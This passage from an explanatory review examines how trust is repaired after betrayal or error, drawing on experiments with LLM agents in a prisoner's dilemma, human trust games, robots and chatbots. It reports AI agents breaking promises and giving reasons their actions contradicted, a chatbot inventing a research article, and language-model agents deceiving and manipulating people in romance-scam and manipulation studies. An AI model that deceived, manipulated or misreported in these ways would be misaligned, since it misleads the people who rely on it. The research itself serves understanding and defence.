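| Model | Free apology: apologiser then cooperated | Free apology: partner then cooperated | Apologies with compensation | With compensation: apologiser then cooperated | With compensation: partner then cooperated |
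|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini reliably predicted that the model would cooperate next. Claude was also more likely to cooperate if it had apologised, and cooperated only 41% of the time when it hadn't apologised. Mistral's apologies predicted little, and after mutual defection it cooperated less often when it had apologised (49%) than when it hadn't (94%).

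Gemini's results are the best evidence that compensation persuades the partner to cooperate. After exploiting its partner and apologising, Gemini always cooperated, whether or not it had paid compensation. The partner cooperated in all eight cases with a payment but in only four of the 22 without one. Claude's results point the other way, with both copies cooperating in three of the 14 cases with compensation and nine of the 16 without it.

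Some agents broke their word. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both agents cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. The reasons agents gave were no more reliable. When agents had exploited their partner and gave "repair trust" as their reason, both copies cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's cases but only 23% of Mistral's.

Other mismatches may have occurred because agents misunderstood the game. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and agents sometimes described mutual Option A as cooperation. In the experiment with compensation, when Mistral's partner had exploited it, Mistral apologised in all 30 cases, paid nothing and encouraged both agents to choose Option A. It then defected every time, as it had proposed, while its partner cooperated in 21 cases. A partner who judges an agent by whether it keeps its word would miss this kind of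 error.

The design limits what these results can show about sincerity. The researchers set the moves in the earlier round, so an agent apologised for a move it had never made. The prompt also told the agent that it had chosen that move, so there was no accident to explain. The experiment ended after one more move, and the compensation didn't affect any later payoff, so an agent lost nothing by paying 5 points except in the scenario it had been given. By contrast, the payment in Ohtsubo and Watanabe's model works because an exploiter really would lose by making it.

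The agents decided for themselves whether to apologise or pay, so the cases with and without payment may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear whether Mistral's apologies were unconvincing or Mistral was hard to convince, because both agents were copies of the same model. The second seems likely to be a large part of it, since in the experiment with compensation, exploited Mistral agents defected next in 59 of 60 cases, compared with two of 60 for exploited GPT-5.5 agents. Pairing different models and assigning payments at random would separate the two explanations.

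### Taking back an accusation

None of these experiments included a false accusation, so we have to work out what an accuser should do from the kind of harm done. Much of the repair is easier to verify than good intent, because the accused can see whether the accuser has deleted a post, reopened an account or returned a penalty.

Suppose Ann misreads Bob's cooperation as a defection and retaliates. Bob gets 0 points in that round instead of 3, so a payment of 3 points would make up for his loss. But if Ann pays and leaves the false defection in her record, she will go on underestimating him. With a prior of 0.95 and 10% noise, she now puts the chance that he is friendly at 0.68. If his next move goes wrong by accident, her estimate will fall to 0.19 and she will probably retaliate again. If she had corrected the record, the same accident would have lowered it only to 0.68.

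An AI agent that has wrongly accused someone should apologise and correct any note it kept of the accusation. If it published the accusation, it should also post a correction everywhere it shared the link. Otherwise, readers who saw only the accusation will go on believing it, however sincerely the agent has apologised to the person it accused.

The accused party shouldn't apologise for something it didn't do just to end the quarrel. The other side may record the apology as an admission and give the accused less benefit of the doubt next time. A guilty party could deny the act just as easily, so a denial needs the same support as an explanation. If Bob has a record of his move that he could not have altered, he should show it to Ann. Without such a record, he can still say that their records differ and offer to cooperate in the next round, which doesn't require either of them to admit fault.

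## Experiments on restoring people's trust in machines

An apology admits fault, and whether that helps restore trust depends on what people think went wrong. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which humans broke trust, and much of the research on machines builds on these experiments.

### Apologising for incompetence, denying dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter said the candidate had been accused in her last job of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version, she had allegedly not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other, she had allegedly done it on purpose. The candidate then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed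 office politics.

When the job candidate was accused of ignorance, an apology generally worked better than a denial. When she was accused of dishonesty, students rated her integrity higher and were more willing to hire her if she denied it. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge character. Most people think a skilled person can have a bad day, so they treat one failure as weak evidence of incompetence. But they think an honest person never cheats, so they treat one act of cheating as strong evidence of dishonesty. An apology admits the act and signals that the offender will do better. After a failure of competence, the admission does little damage and the signal is believable, but after an act of dishonesty, the admission does more damage than the signal can repair.

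In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the candidate was guilty. The difference between the two kinds of accusation remained. Students trusted a guilty candidate less if she had denied the charge, and an innocent one less if she had apologised. But when she was guilty of misfiling on purpose, students penalised her hardly any more for lying about it than for admitting it.

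Neither response repaired trust completely. According to *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), silence isn't a good alternative because it neither disputes guilt nor signals improvement.

Misattributed hostility doesn't quite match either of Kim and colleagues' cases. Their candidate denied everything, whereas someone who causes an accident usually did the harmful act without intending it. A company whose billing agent charges a customer twice has to admit the charge and deny that it was deliberate: "A fault in our software charged you twice, and nobody chose to do it." If the customer believes this, he will see the double charge as incompetence, for which an apology works. Kim and colleagues did not test a response that admits the act but denies the intent.

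### Why deception does lasting damage

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, the player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing it tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictitious and returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Players learned its decision even when they had kept the money.

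Before each of the first two rounds, half the players received a message falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some players received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

Among players who hadn't been lied to, the promise raised the share who passed their money in round 3 by 58 percentage points. By round 6 the difference was 7 points, because the partner's conduct had persuaded players who received no promise to pass their money too. The apology on its own made no significant difference at any later stage. Among players who had been lied to, a new promise raised the share in round 3 by only about 7 points.

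The lies had a much longer effect. Among players who received no later message, the lies still lowered the share who passed by 36 percentage points in round 6. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that passing would eventually level off at 89% without the lies and 52% with them. Their conclusion that trust never fully recovers from deception goes further than the data, because the estimate extends a curve fitted to four rounds of good conduct, but the gap showed no sign of closing in those rounds.

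Lying was also less profitable overall. Averaged over all the later messages, a partner that lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one that took the money without lying. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48, and would have been about $3 behind by the end of round 6.

Schweitzer and colleagues had expected deception to do more damage because it shows that the harmful act was intentional. A partner who returns nothing may be greedy, careless or confused about the rules, but one who first promises to return $12 appears to have planned it. An AI agent can give this impression by accident. If it writes "I have sent the payment" and the payment service then drops the request, the payee sees both a missing payment and a false statement. An agent can avoid appearing to lie in this way by waiting for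 confirmation before it reports a payment.

### Two readings of a machine's mistake

Researchers often divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence (goodwill toward the person who trusts). *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, points out that such agents can have either ability or integrity without the other. For example, an agent may write an excellent e-mail that it had no permission to send.

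If an AI assistant cancels its owner's meeting with a client, the owner may think that it misread the calendar (a failure of ability), ignored her instruction to ask first (a failure of integrity), or favours the client or the company that built it over her (a failure of benevolence). The cancellation is the same in each case, just as the tax return was the same in both versions of Kim and colleagues' interview.

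Which repair could work depends on what she thinks went wrong. If she thinks the assistant misread the calendar, she needs an apology, a new appointment and some reason to believe it will read the calendar correctly next time. If she thinks it overstepped its authority, better calendar reading won't reassure her, but removing its permission to cancel meetings might. If she thinks it is working for someone else, she may take a warm apology as more manipulation, so she needs evidence about its instructions and who benefits from them. A repair that suits one belief can increase distrust in someone who holds another. For example, telling someone who suspects a deliberate overcharge that the billing system is highly reliable makes an innocent error seem less likely.

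### Robots that keep making mistakes

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested whether a robot can repair trust more than once. In the study, 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of the four responses had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023).

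The wording such robots use helps to explain why repeated attempts to repair trust become less effective. For a related experiment in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) recruited 400 people for an online warehouse task. A robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number against a screen. The robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth tries. Depending on the group, it then apologised, promised to do better, or claimed that it had picked the right box and something else must have gone wrong. In a fourth group the robot stayed silent after its mistakes, and in a fifth it made none.

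A robot that promised at box 3 to improve broke its promise when it failed at box 6, and by box 9 it had broken its word twice. The denial was also false, and participants could see the wrong number on the box. The experiment can therefore show how people respond when a robot contradicts visible evidence, but not how they respond to a true denial.

Before the task, participants answered questions about whether the robot could have feelings and form intentions. These beliefs affected how well apologies and denials worked. This may matter for misattributed hostility, since someone who thinks a robot has no intentions can hardly suspect it of malice. People who could suspect a robot of malice may therefore respond differently to its apologies, but the robot in this experiment had no motive for picking the wrong box.

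Studies of the same kind of repair have produced conflicting results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. Differences between participants may explain some of the conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, cite evidence that individual attitudes affect how well a repair works.

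Some repairs may have failed because the robot erred again a few minutes later, leaving little time for trust to recover. These experiments may therefore understate how much one repair can do after a single mistake.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people use a real four-legged robot for two tasks modelled on construction work, fetching materials and counting bricks. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the gain was in how they rated the robot's communication, while their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is sensible, since an apology shows that a robot can communicate but gives no evidence that it can do the task. The robot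 apologised to everyone, so some of the recovery might have happened without the apology.

### A delivery robot and four kinds of message

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, inferred trust from people's behavior. In each of 60 trials in a simulated hospital, participants could let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made on its own. After a failure, it sent one of four kinds of message.

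The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each person's trust is either high or low and can change after every trial. People with high trust let the robot deliver alone in 91% to 100% of trials, depending on the delivery's difficulty. People with low trust did so about half the time. The table gives the estimated chance that trust stayed high or recovered after each event.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
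|---|---|---|
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial was the best way to keep trust, but it did not win back lost trust. Only the long explanation and the apology with a promise did, and both were less effective than one successful delivery. Each successful delivery had a 21% chance of restoring high trust in a person with low trust, so that person would need about five on average.

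The differences between messages are very uncertain. The analysis covered 16 people and 960 trials. Even if everyone had always let the robot deliver alone, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 per message. The gap between 10% and 4% may come from a few cases. Each trial also introduced a robot with a different name, so the study measured trust in a group of robots rather than forgiveness of one.

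Mangalindan and colleagues advise designers to use a denial only when it is true. The same caution applies to the long explanations they tested. One explanation was that a camera lens had been smudged and a staff member had cleaned it, so the failure wouldn't happen again. But the robots went on failing a quarter of the time, so the most effective message for regaining trust had given people a false reason to expect improvement.

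### A refusal with a reason

Of these robot experiments, the one closest to a case of suspected ill will involves a robot that refuses to help. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when the player called. It told half the players only "I'm busy," and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, it was helping with the evacuation and returned after 30 seconds.

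Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. The last column is from the end of the game.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Reason given | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation hardly reduced the first drop in trust, but players who received it regained almost all their trust. Their ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork also rose over the game, while the other group's ratings fell. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal first and think about the reason later. If so, an explanation may do little to prevent immediate retaliation, and its benefit depends on whether the person waits before reacting.

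The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each group had only 19 players, and scores on a longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, fell almost equally in both groups, by 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 with it. The difference in recovery therefore depends on the measure.

Still, this experiment reproduces an important feature of misattributed hostility, because the player saw the refusal correctly but didn't know the priority behind it. The matplotlib agent was in much the same position when a maintainer closed its request with only a brief reason.

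### Apologies from chatbots

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues showed 162 people conversations between a fictional user, Alice, and a chatbot. The chatbot made one of three errors: it got the time of a reservation wrong, invented a research article, or suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman. It then gave a rote apology (just "I'm sorry"), an empathic one that mentioned the harm to Alice, or an explanatory one that gave the cause of the error. In every version, the chatbot went on to give a correct or suitable answer. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred.

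| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory preferred to empathic, and empathic to rote |
| Invented article | No clear preference |
| Biased career advice | Empathic preferred to both others |
| All errors together | Explanatory preferred to empathic, and empathic to rote |

After giving biased advice, the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this explanation as an excuse. They saw the error as a moral failure, so they wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the harm and take responsibility. Others didn't think the suggestion called for an apology. People who see the same reply can disagree about whether anything needs repair and how to repair it.

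Studies also conflict about whether a machine should blame itself. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen, in which a robot that had departed from a person's instructions regained the most trust by blaming outside factors and the least by admitting a failure of integrity. Ashktorab and colleagues cite work in which accepting responsibility preserved more trust than shifting blame. The machine's design may explain part of this conflict. Ashktorab and colleagues also cite Kim and Song, who found that human-like agents restored more trust when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents when they blamed their surroundings.

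Participants in the chatbot study chose between apologies addressed to someone else. The study measured which apology they preferred, not whether they would trust the chatbot or use it again after it had harmed them. When the researchers asked separately about trusting the chatbot's next answer, participants were more willing to trust it after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article or the biased advice. People may therefore prefer one apology and still not trust the chatbot.

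### Saying, relying and deserving

People can say they trust a machine without using it, or use it because they have no choice. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, players risked their own money and were free to refuse, and their reported trust closely matched their choices. Only 24 of 262 players ever reported more trust in a round when they kept their money than in a round when they passed it.

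Reliance is less closely tied to trust when the partner is a machine. Participants in the hospital experiment who had low trust in the robots still let them deliver alone about half the time. Players in the firefighting game needed the robot for some fires whether they trusted it or not. A worker who can't turn off a scheduling agent will go on using it after it offends her, so her continued use isn't evidence that her trust has been repaired. To measure renewed reliance, an experimenter has to offer a workable alternative and see whether people return to the machine. For this purpose, Naderi and colleagues included a question about delegating the task to the robot again.

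Renewed reliance may also be a mistake. In the hospital experiment, participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered successfully and lost 100 when it failed. Letting it deliver alone earned 12.5 points on average, while steering it themselves always earned 30. The robot would have had to succeed 87% of the time for both choices to earn the same on average. Steering took more effort, so some people may reasonably have let the robot deliver alone. But whenever a message persuaded participants to do so, their expected score fell by 17.5 points per delivery.

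An honest explanation should sometimes reduce trust. When Ashktorab and colleagues' chatbot explained why it had invented an article, it said that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. It then recommended another article. A careful reader would learn that the new reference might be false too. Even a sincere-sounding apology would harm her if it made her trust that reference without looking it up.

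*CRiDiT* (2026) describes software that compares a person's trust in an AI system with a changing score for the system. The system's score fell 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the person's trust didn't change. In four cases, people who trusted the system too much received an additional explanation, and in three of those their trust rose further. These numbers are very small, but they illustrate the danger of judging an explanation by whether it raises trust.

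A deceptive agent can also be very good at winning trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people spent a week exchanging messages with two partners, a person and a language-model agent, who both used the methods of romance scammers. They trusted the agent much more than the person. In one conversation, the agent nearly gave itself away but recovered and built a close emotional bond with the participant. By the usual measure, that was a successful repair. Twenty of the 22 participants identified the agent, but only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI.

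Lower trust can be the better outcome. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language-model agent tried to manipulate people, and an interface pointed out its tactics to half of them. The people shown its tactics rated its good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others. After the researchers told everyone about the agent's real incentive, the people who had been shown its tactics still rated its advice lower than the others did.

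But trust in AI in general fell in both groups. Someone who has dealt with one manipulative agent may trust the next one less from the start, and so read an honest agent's mistakes as hostile. The honest agent then has to repair trust that the earlier one damaged.

### From plain errors to suspected hostility

Few of these experiments involve a machine that people suspect of wanting to harm them. In their review, Esterwood and Robert (2022) observed that research on human–robot interaction had not explicitly examined failures of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to serve another. The field still concentrates on ordinary errors. For example, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan to test whether jokes help a warehouse robot regain trust after minor and serious mistakes.

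Some findings probably carry over to suspected hostility. The messages in the robot experiments were non-binding, and they affected trust much less than later conduct did. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, good conduct also restored most of the trust in a partner who had taken all the money but told no lies. With repeated harm, apologies should lose their effect at least as fast when people suspect malice as when they don't, because each new incident adds to the evidence of intent.

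The advice to apologise carries over less well to misattributed hostility. It comes mainly from failures of competence, where no one is accused of bad intent. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a truthful denial would work better than an apology against such an accusation, but the candidate in their study was accused of dishonesty toward the tax authorities, not hostility toward the person judging her.

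People may also find good conduct less convincing from a suspected enemy. A robot that picks the correct box seven times out of ten has shown roughly how reliable it is, because it gains nothing by picking the wrong one. But an agent that keeps seven agreements out of ten may have kept the easy ones and broken the three that mattered most, so to judge it, a person needs to know what it stood to gain each time.
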